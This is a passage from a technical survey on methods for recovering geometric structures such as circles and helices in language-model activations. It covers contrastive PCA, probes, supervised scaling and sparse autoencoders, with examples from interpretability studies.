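They also warn that subtracting the whole average, rather than each activation's component along it, can introduce spurious signals. Subtracting the same vector $T$ from two activations adds $-T$ to both, which can make them resemble each other even if neither contained $T$. The same can happen with token means computed from a different kind of text, or from running each token alone. If the token's trace has faded by the layer under study, subtracting its full vector adds an inverted copy.

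Another option is to record the activation at a later token. In prompts of the form "Tuesday is", the day varies but the recorded token is always "is", so any weekday structure there must have arrived through attention. If no circle appears, the model may not have moved information about the day to that position. If a circle does appear, it still needs checking, because attention can also copy the identity of the earlier token. Comparing "Tuesday is" with "Tue is" would help distinguish weekday structure from copied token identity.

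### Differences between paired prompts

Pairing prompts removes variation that would be hard to list token by token. Suppose that question $i$ has these activations with the answers "Yes" ($+$) and "No" ($-$):

$$x_i^{\pm} = c_i \pm (a + y_i v) + \varepsilon_i^{\pm}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the content of the question, $a$ is the effect of the answer word, and $v$ is a direction for truth. The value $y_i$ is 1 if "Yes" is correct and $-1$ if "No" is. If each answer is correct half the time, subtracting the average for each answer removes $a$. The difference within the pair is then

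$$d_i = 2y_i v + (\varepsilon_i^{+}-\varepsilon_i^{-}).$$

The content cancels without anyone having to describe it, which is why PCA could nearly match Burns and colleagues' own method, contrast-consistent search.

In their results for the model T0, the first component of the differences reached 65.3% accuracy, while a search for a direction along which the differences form two clumps reached 79.0%. They left T0 out of their averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets, but the gap still suggests that something other than truth had more variance in some of these differences.

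Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They paired each review with two statements, one saying that its sentiment is positive and the other that it is negative. On these prompts, PCA and the other unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and the first component instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

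The result is surprising at first, because both prompts in a pair end with the same added word. A fixed effect of that word would have cancelled. The word must therefore have changed how the activation depends on the answer before it. With $h_i=\pm1$ for the two words, the difference becomes

$$d_i = 2y_i v + 2h_i u + \text{noise},$$

and PCA follows whichever of $u$ and $v$ is longer. The sentiment had not vanished. It was still visible in the first three components, though less prominently than the added word, and classifiers trained with labels worked well throughout the experiments.

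Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that "banana" is an artificial distractor, so they also tried a more natural one, inserting a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", at random. The unlabelled methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The direction may only encode whether Alice's word matches the answer word, which would be another interaction of the same kind, so this result doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

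A subtler distractor affected PCA less. The prompts said that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, but did not state her answer to the current question. Contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's presumed opinion in almost half of its runs, which differed only in their random starting point. PCA still mostly identified the correct topic, although a plot of the first three components showed four clusters, one for each combination of topic and presumed opinion.

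Contrast-consistent search was meant to avoid such distractors by looking for answers that behave like probabilities. It trains a probe with outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two prompts in a pair and minimises

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The loss is low when the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions can achieve this, because setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss exactly zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it. But the method's predictions agreed with those of PCA more often than expected from their accuracies alone, which suggests that both mostly follow whatever is most prominent in the differences.

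*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising activations within clusters to cancel a prominent distractor before the search begins. It reports better results with this step, but also finds that distractors generally affect standard contrast-consistent search less than Farquhar and colleagues had suggested. The method resembles subtracting token means, with clusters in place of tokens, and should have the same weakness. If the clusters follow the variable of interest, normalising within them removes it.

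### Contrastive PCA

Paired prompts need a counterpart for every example. Contrastive PCA needs only a second collection of data with the same unwanted variation. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, define it by replacing the usual covariance matrix with

$$C = C_X - \alpha\, C_Y ,$$

where $C_X$ is the covariance of the target data, which contain the structure, and $C_Y$ is that of the background data. The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are directions that vary a lot in the target and little in the background. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary PCA. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it amounts to deleting every direction in which the background varies and running PCA on the rest.

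In their demonstration, the target was 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones on top of photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components reflected the grass and hardly separated the digits. With other photographs of grass as the background and $\alpha=2$, the digits formed two clusters. Using pictures of bicycles or the sky as the background gave similar results, because the background only needs a pattern of variation similar to the target's.

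Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, write down a statistical model that shows why this works:

$$x = Sz + Wt + \mu_x + \varepsilon, \qquad y = Sz + \mu_y + \varepsilon .$$

The columns of $S$ span the variation that both datasets share, and those of $W$ (here not the within-token covariance) span what only the target has. If the hidden variables $z$ and $t$ are independent with variance 1, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then

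$$C_X-\alpha C_Y = WW^\top + (1-\alpha)(SS^\top+\sigma^2 I).$$

At $\alpha=1$ only the target's own structure remains.

For the 50-token example, a good background would contain the same tokens in texts where the angle doesn't vary. The range of $\alpha$ that puts the circle in the first two components depends on the background.

| Variance in the background | Values of $\alpha$ that work |
|---|---|
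| all the token variance, no circle | above 0.75 |
| half the token variance, no circle | above 1.5 |
| all the token variance, half the circle's variance | 0.86 to 2 |
| all the token variance, all the circle's variance | none |

The method tolerates a background with too little token variation fairly well, but it can fail completely if the background contains the structure being sought. Ordinary text would therefore be a risky background for finding any feature that is common in it. Using a background of texts without the feature requires some idea of what the feature is.

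Abid and colleagues try 40 values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1,000, group those that lead to similar planes, and show one plot from each group. Very large values are unsuitable for small sets of prompts. With 400 background activations in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,697 dimensions have no background variance because there are too few samples, so an unlimited $\alpha$ would leave unwanted variation in those dimensions untouched.

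### Learning which directions to ignore

Contrastive PCA subtracts one variance from another. The alternative is to divide, looking for directions in which wanted variation is large compared with unwanted variation. Linear discriminant analysis, which Orzechowska and Baayen used to classify Polish words, does this with labels. For any number of groups, it solves

$$\Sigma_B w = \lambda\, \Sigma_W w ,$$

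where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between the groups and $\Sigma_W$ is again the covariance within them. Stretching the activations along some direction changes both sides equally and leaves the ratios $\lambda$ as they were, so this method avoids PCA's dependence on scale.

An early use in language models was to study analogies. If a model represents "capital of" as one direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern, and the four points should form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that such sets of words were typically far from parallelograms in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. When they ran PCA on the differences between words, the first component mainly measured the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than the other three names.

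Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, with one group of word pairs per relation, to project out such distractors. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer, and the differences for each relation formed tighter clusters. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the method selects directions that tighten these clusters. Testing on word pairs left out of the fit would be stricter. The link between the first component and word length doesn't depend on the fit, though, and is a clear case of a surface feature accounting for more variance than meaning. Some of the other distractors had no obvious linguistic property.

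Paraphrases make it possible to estimate unwanted directions without naming them. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences, each around one original, such as "What is the official language of France?". A group has 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a changed meaning, from "What is the national currency of France?" to questions on unrelated topics. They subtract the original's activation at the last token from those of the variants and compute the average squared movement in each direction, $S_{\text{sp}}$ for paraphrases and $S_{\text{sc}}$ for changed meanings. The method keeps the directions with the largest $\lambda$ in

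$$S_{\text{sc}}\, v = \lambda\,(S_{\text{sp}}+\epsilon I)\,v .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ is necessary because half of each group is held back for testing. The remaining ten paraphrases can span at most ten directions, and in many other directions the ratio would be infinite or undefined without $\epsilon$.

To compare methods, they use a measure called nuisance projection energy. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of two groups about different topics, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions a method has chosen. The measure is

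$$E_{\text{nuis}} = \frac{\|(I-UU^\top)\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

the share of the squared distance between the two groups that lies outside the chosen directions. Low values are better. For LLaMA, the results were:

| Layer | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Invariant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.885 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.957 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
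| 16 | 0.969 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

At layer 16, the leading PCA directions contain only 3% of the difference between the two topics. A random subspace with 32 of the 4,096 dimensions, the size used in several of the paper's experiments, would contain about 0.8%. Contrastive PCA, which subtracts one kind of variation from the other, removes most of the problem. The main gain therefore comes from contrasting the two kinds of variation, and dividing instead of subtracting adds less.

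The figure for PCA at layer 16 is extreme. In another comparison, which covered five models, PCA left between 0.26 and 0.73 outside its subspace at every layer after layer 0. Despite its name, the measure also doesn't test how well a method removes paraphrase variation, because a subspace that contained the whole activation would score a perfect zero.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this separately by replacing part of one sentence's activation with the corresponding part from another sentence. They measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the chosen part changed the predictions by 0.040 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and by 0.360 when it had a different meaning. The chosen part therefore depends much more on meaning than on wording. Replacing the discarded part instead changed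 the predictions by 0.138 for a paraphrase and 0.114 for a different meaning, so that part also affects the output. The researchers think it still holds some information about meaning.

Token identity could explain part of these results. Some paraphrases turn a question into an instruction, so the last token changes from a question mark to a full stop, while the examples with changed meanings usually keep the original punctuation. The method would then learn to ignore the last token's identity, which is useful here. But the changed sentences also contain different words, such as "currency" for "language", and the method counts any trace of those words as meaning. When a word and the meaning change together, the method keeps both, which is the opposite fault to that of subtracting token means.

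A smaller test used edits that stay closer to the original wording, such as adding a negation or swapping who did what. At layer 4, the measure was 0.284 for PCA, 0.128 for contrastive PCA and 0.012 for invariant features. The methods rank in the same order as in the main comparison, but PCA does much better here.

Knowing which subspace contains meaning doesn't tell us which directions to plot within it. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) therefore trained a set of 256 directions on similar data from seven models. The training rewards rebuilding each change of meaning from at most 32 directions and penalises responses to paraphrases. They divided the squared response to changes of meaning by the squared response to paraphrases, so a ratio above 1 means that a set of directions responds more to meaning.

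| Directions | Ratio, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|
| Invariant atoms | 1.05 to 2.05 |
| Trained only to rebuild changes of meaning | 0.58 to 1.02 |
| PCA | 0.58 to 0.93 |
| Random | 0.57 to 0.86 |

The ratios for random directions suggest that rewording a sentence usually moved its activation further than changing its meaning did, which would help explain why PCA was hardly better than chance. Directions trained only to reconstruct changes of meaning, much as a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, did no better than PCA overall, because they also needed examples of what to ignore.

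The learned directions also worked on paraphrase styles left out of training, with ratios from 1.13 to 3.32. On new topics the ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, with DeepSeek's model slightly below 1. The individual directions were only partly reproducible. When Ahtesham and Zhong repeated the training from the same starting directions, between 24% and 47% of the directions, depending on the model, had a close match in another run (a cosine similarity above 0.9). The subspaces spanned by the directions agreed better, with a similarity of 0.81 to 0.89. A shape that appears in the whole subspace is therefore more likely to recur than one that depends on a particular pair of directions.

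## Searching with labels for a variable chosen in advance

A researcher who already knows which variable to look for can label every activation with that variable's value. They can then search for directions along which the activations change with the variable, even if those directions have little variance and other properties of the activations vary too.

### PCA on class means

The simplest method adds one step before PCA. For each value $v$ of the variable, average the $N$ activations that share it,

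$$\bar{x}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,y_i=v} x_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of activation $i$. Then run PCA on these class means instead of the individual activations.

Averaging shrinks the token variance, and in the 50-token example, averages over 100 activations were enough for the circle to appear in the top principal components. The number needed depends on how many values the angle takes. With a very large number of values, five activations per average would be enough. Many variables, such as the month, have only about a dozen values, and five activations per average is far too few for them.

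Suppose the angle takes 12 evenly spaced values. Tokens and noise together leave a variance of $110/N$ among the averages. Twelve points span at most 11 directions, so this variance falls into 11 components, averaging about $10/N$ each, though by chance the largest has about $17/N$. The circle has a variance of about 0.55 in each of its two directions (dividing by 11, as is usual for 12 points).

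| Activations per average | Circle components, including leftover noise | Largest other component | Token variance relative to the circle's, for single activations in the same plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | components too mixed to say |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 700 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

With 10 activations per average, the leftover token variance hides the circle, and with 30 the circle's variance starts to exceed it. The last column is for projecting single activations onto the plane found from the averages. That plane tilts slightly towards the token directions, which blurs the ring because single activations still have their full token variance. A clean ring of single activations requires about 700 activations per average, or 8,400 in all.

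A balanced design needs far fewer activations. If every angle occurs equally often with each of the 50 tokens, the token vectors add the same vector to every class mean, and PCA removes it when it centres the data. If some tokens occur mostly with certain angles, their effect on the class means remains after centring, however many activations the researcher collects.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

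Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line will break, a language model needs to track the number of characters since the last break, although it reads tokens rather than characters. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, which gave them a character count for every token.

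They averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages lie along a curve that looks like a helix, and in the next three the same curve twists in a more complicated way. A linear probe for the count had already reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. Such a high score doesn't require a straight line, because a curve can wind through six dimensions while advancing steadily along one of them.

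The labels came fairly late in this work. The researchers first tried probes and interventions without looking at any learned features, and made little progress. They later concluded that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made more progress with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. On one prompt, two features active on the last word seemed to respond to particular stretches of a line, one from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. The researchers then averaged every feature's activity at each character count and found ten features that rise and fall smoothly, one after another, over wider and wider ranges.

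When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. The dictionary therefore indicated which variable to label, and PCA on the class means then showed the shape of its representation. To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count. Replacing it within the six dimensions alone changed where the model broke the line.

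Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the analysis in Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. At layer 5, three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the 150 averages. As the count grows, the averages rotate in the plane of two of these components and rise almost steadily along the third, which traces a helix. Individual tokens also follow this curve, but much more loosely. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of their variance, apparently measured within three probe directions rather than the whole activation.

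### Averages and single activations

Individual activations can lie far from the class means. In the 50-token example, the class means approach a ring of radius 1, but the token vectors have a length of about 10, so every activation is about ten radii away from the ring. If the activations for one value fall into two clusters, their mean lies in the gap between the clusters.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* includes this caution about its own results. The study ran PCA on class means for five ordered variables in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

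| Variable | Number of values | Components that typically hold 90% of the variance among the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 1 |
| Column in a table | 9 | 1 |
| Row in a table | 15 | 1 to 4 |
| Indentation of Python code | 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 9 | 4 to 5 |

A single component can account for nearly all the variance without placing the variable's values in order along a line. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the average activations at depths 2 to 10 all point in almost the same direction, while the average at depth 0 points in a different one. A component that only separated depth 0 from the other depths would therefore account for most of the variance.

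Bracket depth also correlates with particular bracket characters. Probes for depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data, which the researchers attribute to this correlation. The bracket averages probably contain some of the same token signal. Table columns are a better example because probes for them were at least 98% accurate on new data.

The averages gave the opposite result for the size of numbers. Probes predicted number size moderately well on new data, with an $R^2$ of 0.54 to 0.69, but the leading components of the averages showed no clear order.

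PCA can also miss a shape that the averages do contain. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) built a test with a known answer. Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations towards one of eight unrelated features. At each token, the active feature stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text.

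PCA on the eight class means in the small model showed a ring with the classes in the right order, but the ring was partly an artefact. After a change from feature 2 to feature 3, for example, the activations can still reflect feature 2 for a few tokens. This pulls each class mean towards its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change in each document, the ring disappeared from the first two components.

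Jerpelea then looked for the ring directly, by choosing the vectors $u$ and $v$ that best fit

$$\bar{x}_k \approx u\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{8} + v\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{8}, \qquad k=1,\dots,8 .$$

The fit explained 38% of the variance among the averages. This is weak evidence by itself, because a fit of this kind would explain about 29% of the variance among eight random points (two of their seven dimensions). The comparison with other orders is much stronger evidence. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight features around a ring, the true order fitted best. In two control models, whose training text did not follow the ring, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle. Jerpelea suggests that the model needs most of its activation space for ordinary features of language, which would explain why the ring isn't dominant.

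### Averages for roles

Class means work for unordered values too. *The Assistant Axis* uses them to study the characters that a chat model can play. The researchers wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as a jester or an editor, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged how well each response fitted the role. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for responses that adopted the role fully and those that adopted it partly, so some roles have two averages.

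Every role was asked the same questions, so differences between the questions largely cancel out. The first component from PCA on the averages was easy to interpret, with bards, ghosts and similar characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The ranking of roles along this component was nearly the same in all three models studied, with correlations above 0.92.

The average for the model's ordinary behaviour, without a role, also lies very near one end of this component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. The second and third components are harder to name and less similar across models.

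These averages still contain the words that each role tends to use. A pirate and a lawyer answer the same question in different vocabulary, and averaging over questions doesn't remove that difference. The researchers also ran the instruct model's responses through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no chat training, and found nearly identical components. They think this shows that the axes exist before chat training. But both versions processed the same text, so some of the similarity could come from the wording.

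For studies of other models, the researchers recommend subtracting the average of all role vectors from the average for ordinary behaviour, because the first component may not be the same kind of axis in every model. In their three models, the direction found by subtraction was fairly close to the first component at the middle layer (cosine similarity above 0.71). Subtraction uses the labels to choose the direction, whereas PCA on averages uses them only to prepare the data.

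### Linear and Fourier probes

A linear probe uses the labels more fully. Its inputs are individual activations $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, and its output is a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i-w^\top x_i-b\right)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, which would fit chance patterns in the data. The solution is

$$w=\left(S+\tfrac{\lambda}{n-1}I\right)^{-1}s_{xy},$$

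where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance with the label. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions with a lot of variance, much as linear discriminant analysis does. In the 50-token example, a probe for $\cos\theta$ can reach an $R^2$ of about 98% with enough data, although its direction holds less than 0.5% of the total variance.

The choice of label matters. A probe for the angle itself, measured from −180° to 180°, would reach only about 60% in the same data, because the angle jumps from 180° to −180° where the circle closes and no linear function of the points on a circle has such a jump. A researcher who tried only this probe would wrongly conclude that the model represents the angle poorly.

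Fourier probes avoid the jump by predicting a sine and a cosine. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, a researcher trains two probes so that

$$w_{\sin}^\top x+b_{\sin}\approx\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad w_{\cos}^\top x+b_{\cos}\approx\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}.$$

Plotting one prediction against the other shows a circle if the model represents $n$ with period $T$. Numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ land on the same point, so a number's position on the circle for $T=10$ gives its last digit.

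In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B for every period from 1 to 150. The inputs were activations at the last token of prompts such as "8+5=", and $n$ was the sum. At layer 18, they recovered circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 (for period 2 the sine is always zero, so the circle is only a pair of points). The first four stood out clearly. The signal for long periods was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because of earlier work and because those periods suit decimal numbers well.

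The same probes gave an unexpected result for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At layer 18, Llama's activations at the end of the question contained the decimal circles. The model apparently adds 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than moving six steps around the circle of twelve months it has at the token for the month. Later layers then turn 14 into February.

Interventions support this account. Feucht and colleagues copied a small subspace of the activation from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then answered with the sum from the months question, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100. When they used the probe directions to set the circles to a different number, the predicted month tended to change to match. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so the probe directions may be only part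 of what later layers use.

Some of the evidence against a twelve-month circle at layer 18 is less secure. Feucht and colleagues looked for that circle only within the top five principal components, where it didn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. They would have missed a weaker circle outside those components. But the copying experiments don't depend on principal components, and they show directly that the model had computed a sum.

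The addition also depends heavily on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that each respond with one of the six periods and write to the matching circle.

Todd and colleagues later tested how much of the model's skill these circles account for. On a harder set of month questions, with intervals of up to 95 months, Llama was right 36.3% of the time. They trained it to make the circles for the two inputs more regular, without training it on the answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to only 37.3%, so most of the useful change took place outside the labelled planes. Copying activations along the 16 directions in which the two models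 differed most recovered most of the gain.

### Supervised multi-dimensional scaling

A Fourier probe assumes a circle. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose a method that can compare several shapes. The researcher supplies activations, a numerical label for each, and a formula $d(y_i,y_j)$ for how far apart two labels would be on the supposed shape. The method then looks for a linear projection $W$, usually to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances by minimising

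$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2 .$$

In these formulas $\delta$ is the difference between two labels scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Supposed shape | Distance between two labels |
|---|---|
| Line | $\lvert\delta\rvert$ |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\lvert\delta\rvert/2)$ |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\lvert\delta\rvert,1-\lvert\delta\rvert))$ |
| Separate clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 otherwise |

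The distance for a circle is the straight-line distance between two points on it, so 31 December is close to 1 January. The line and the semicircle also have versions that use logarithms of the labels.

The output is the projection and a score called stress, computed on activations left out of the fit:

$$\text{stress}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|-d(y_i,y_j)\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d(y_i,y_j)^2}.$$

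Low stress means that the distances between projected activations are close to the intended ones. Large variance doesn't give token identity an advantage, because $W$ can project out any direction that doesn't help match those distances.

Tiblias and colleagues compared four methods using dates of birth. PCA did not show a circle. Linear discriminant analysis separated the dates into groups but does not account for their order. Partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the label, can find only a linear trend unless the researcher transforms the label first. Supervised scaling with the circular distance showed a clear ring.

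The researchers then tried all the shapes on several kinds of time expression in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A circle fitted calendar dates best, and a semicircle usually fitted the years of historical events best. Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line, but the researchers had also spaced these labels logarithmically, which may have produced the result. The shape also depended on the question. At the end of a prompt asking who was oldest, the dates formed a circle, but when the prompt asked who was born in summer, they formed clusters.

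Shuffling the labels tests whether a projection with thousands of adjustable weights can fit the requested shape even when the labels are wrong. When Tiblias and colleagues did this in a control experiment with a linear distance, the negative logarithm of stress, for which higher is better, fell from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5, so the good fit depended on the correct labels.

Choosing between shapes is harder because their scores were often close together, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to rank them. With that many rounds, even a very small advantage can be statistically significant, so the top-ranked shape may be only slightly better than the next. The researchers also raise the possibility that a model represents the same variable in several valid arrangements at once.

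### The Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the need to name a shape. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed label, such as a year $z$. The Manifold Probe also searches for the functions $f(z)$ that the activations predict best. For each one it minimises

$$\sum_i\left(f(z_i)-w^\top x_i-b\right)^2+\lambda_w\|w\|^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz .$$

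The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. Each $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise the constant zero would be a perfect solution. Each $f$ must also be uncorrelated with the functions found before it. Without the penalties, this is canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for finding matching patterns in two sets of variables.

A second step finds the direction $u_k$ in which the activations move as $f_k$ changes, by ordinary regression. The output is a curve, or a surface if $z$ has two coordinates:

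$$\hat\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+u_2f_2(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z).$$

In the 50-token example, the first two functions would be a sine and a cosine of the angle, each with an $R^2$ of about 98%, and no later function would be predictable. To learn that the structure is a circle, the researcher would need only the angles and the assumption that the functions are smooth.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, and trained it on half of each set. At every layer, the most predictable function of the release date was close to the year itself, which agrees with earlier findings that models represent time along a line. Other functions of the date were also predictable. At layer 16, Modell rotated the first five predictable functions so that each concentrated on a short period. The rotated functions roughly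 separated the decades, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on new data. Similar functions of location picked out many individual states.

The model also appears to use the time curve. Modell added the curve's vector for a chosen year, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of a work's title. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of that year. The effect was especially strong at layers 8 and 14 and was gone by layer 20. It also depended strongly on the chosen year.

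The theory behind the probe assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the activations. Release dates aren't fully independent, because titles and artists' names also change over the decades. The probe also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. For smaller sets, Modell suggests first reducing the activations with PCA, but this can discard the feature the probe is meant to find. In the 50-token example, keeping only the top 49 components would remove the circle. The reduction is safe only if it keeps enough components, which a researcher can check by keeping more and seeing whether the results change.

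### What the researcher must know beforehand

All these methods need a named variable, and most give little help in choosing one. Goodfire's researchers write in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the arithmetic study, that they would not have found the addition mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers with Fourier features. Someone who had labelled the sums only by month, from 1 to 12, would have given 2 and 14 the same label and could not have seen that the model represents them differently.

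Even a well-chosen variable may need an unexpected scale. Days of the week have no agreed numbering, so Feucht and colleagues had to find one by trial. When they copied activations between weekday questions and additions, the results made most sense if Monday counted as 5, but when they changed the circles directly, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

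Besides labels, the methods have different requirements. PCA on class means needs only groups, and it can show an unexpected shape if that shape dominates the averages. Fourier probes and supervised scaling need a shape to test, but they can find one that PCA on class means misses, as in Jerpelea's experiment. Supervised scaling ranks the shapes it is given, so one will come first even if none is right. The Manifold Probe doesn't need a shape, but it needs values that lie in a space where smoothness has a meaning, such as a line or a map, so it would not work for a list of animals.

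In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on six concepts, some ordered, such as years, and some not, such as animals. They drew random points from the region each method found, moved a model's activations towards those points, and checked whether the model then wrote about the concept and covered its full variety. Flat subspaces centred on the concept's average activation worked better than single directions. Most of this advantage came from the centre, so it mattered less for steering whether the directions came from PCA, a probe or differences between class means. A curve through the class means did about as well as the best methods, but only for ordered concepts.

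This comparison doesn't measure how well each method recovers a shape. A subspace can make a model write about weekdays without showing that they form a circle. The choice of directions and labels still matters to a researcher who wants the shape. Gurnee and colleagues found that describing a curve this way takes a researcher a lot of time even for a simple count, and they expect it to be much harder for concepts with no obvious numerical scale.

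## Searching without labels for structures nobody has named

A researcher who has no variable in mind can't average activations by its value or train a probe for it, but can still divide the activations into parts without labels and look for shapes in each part. A structure that ranks far down in a PCA of whole activations may rank near the top within its own part. This works only if the method puts the structure in a suitable part. Several of these methods choose the parts by minimising squared reconstruction error, which, like PCA, favours large signals.

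### From a sparse autoencoder to the weekday circle

For each activation $x$, an SAE gives every direction $d_j$ in its dictionary a strength $z_j(x)\ge 0$, and most of these strengths are zero. Training minimises

$$\Big\|x-\sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of nonzero strengths}),$$

with a smoother penalty in place of the count.

Engels and colleagues reasoned that such a dictionary should use many similar directions to represent a circle. Two directions would be enough to reconstruct the circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point. If more directions are spread around the circle, each point needs only the nearest few. In a test with a single artificial circle, increasing the number of directions from two to ten lowered the sparsity penalty from 1.93 to about 1.27, and the ten directions were spread around the whole circle.

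Their search therefore starts from groups of similar directions:

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of directions in the dictionary, and cluster them. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this divided about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster $C$, rebuild every activation from that cluster's directions alone: $\hat{x}^{(C)}=\sum_{j\in C} z_j(x)\,d_j$.
3. Discard the activations for which no direction in the cluster is active.
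4. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and plot the first few components.

Steps 2 and 3 explain why the weekday circle became visible. Step 2 removes variation along all other directions, such as those for position or the next word. Step 3 removes almost all other tokens. If weekday names make up one token in a thousand, the circle's variance over all tokens is about a thousandth of its variance among weekday names.

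The same search found the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century in circular order. The years' circle appears in components 3 and 4 of their cluster. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the search found the days and months again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

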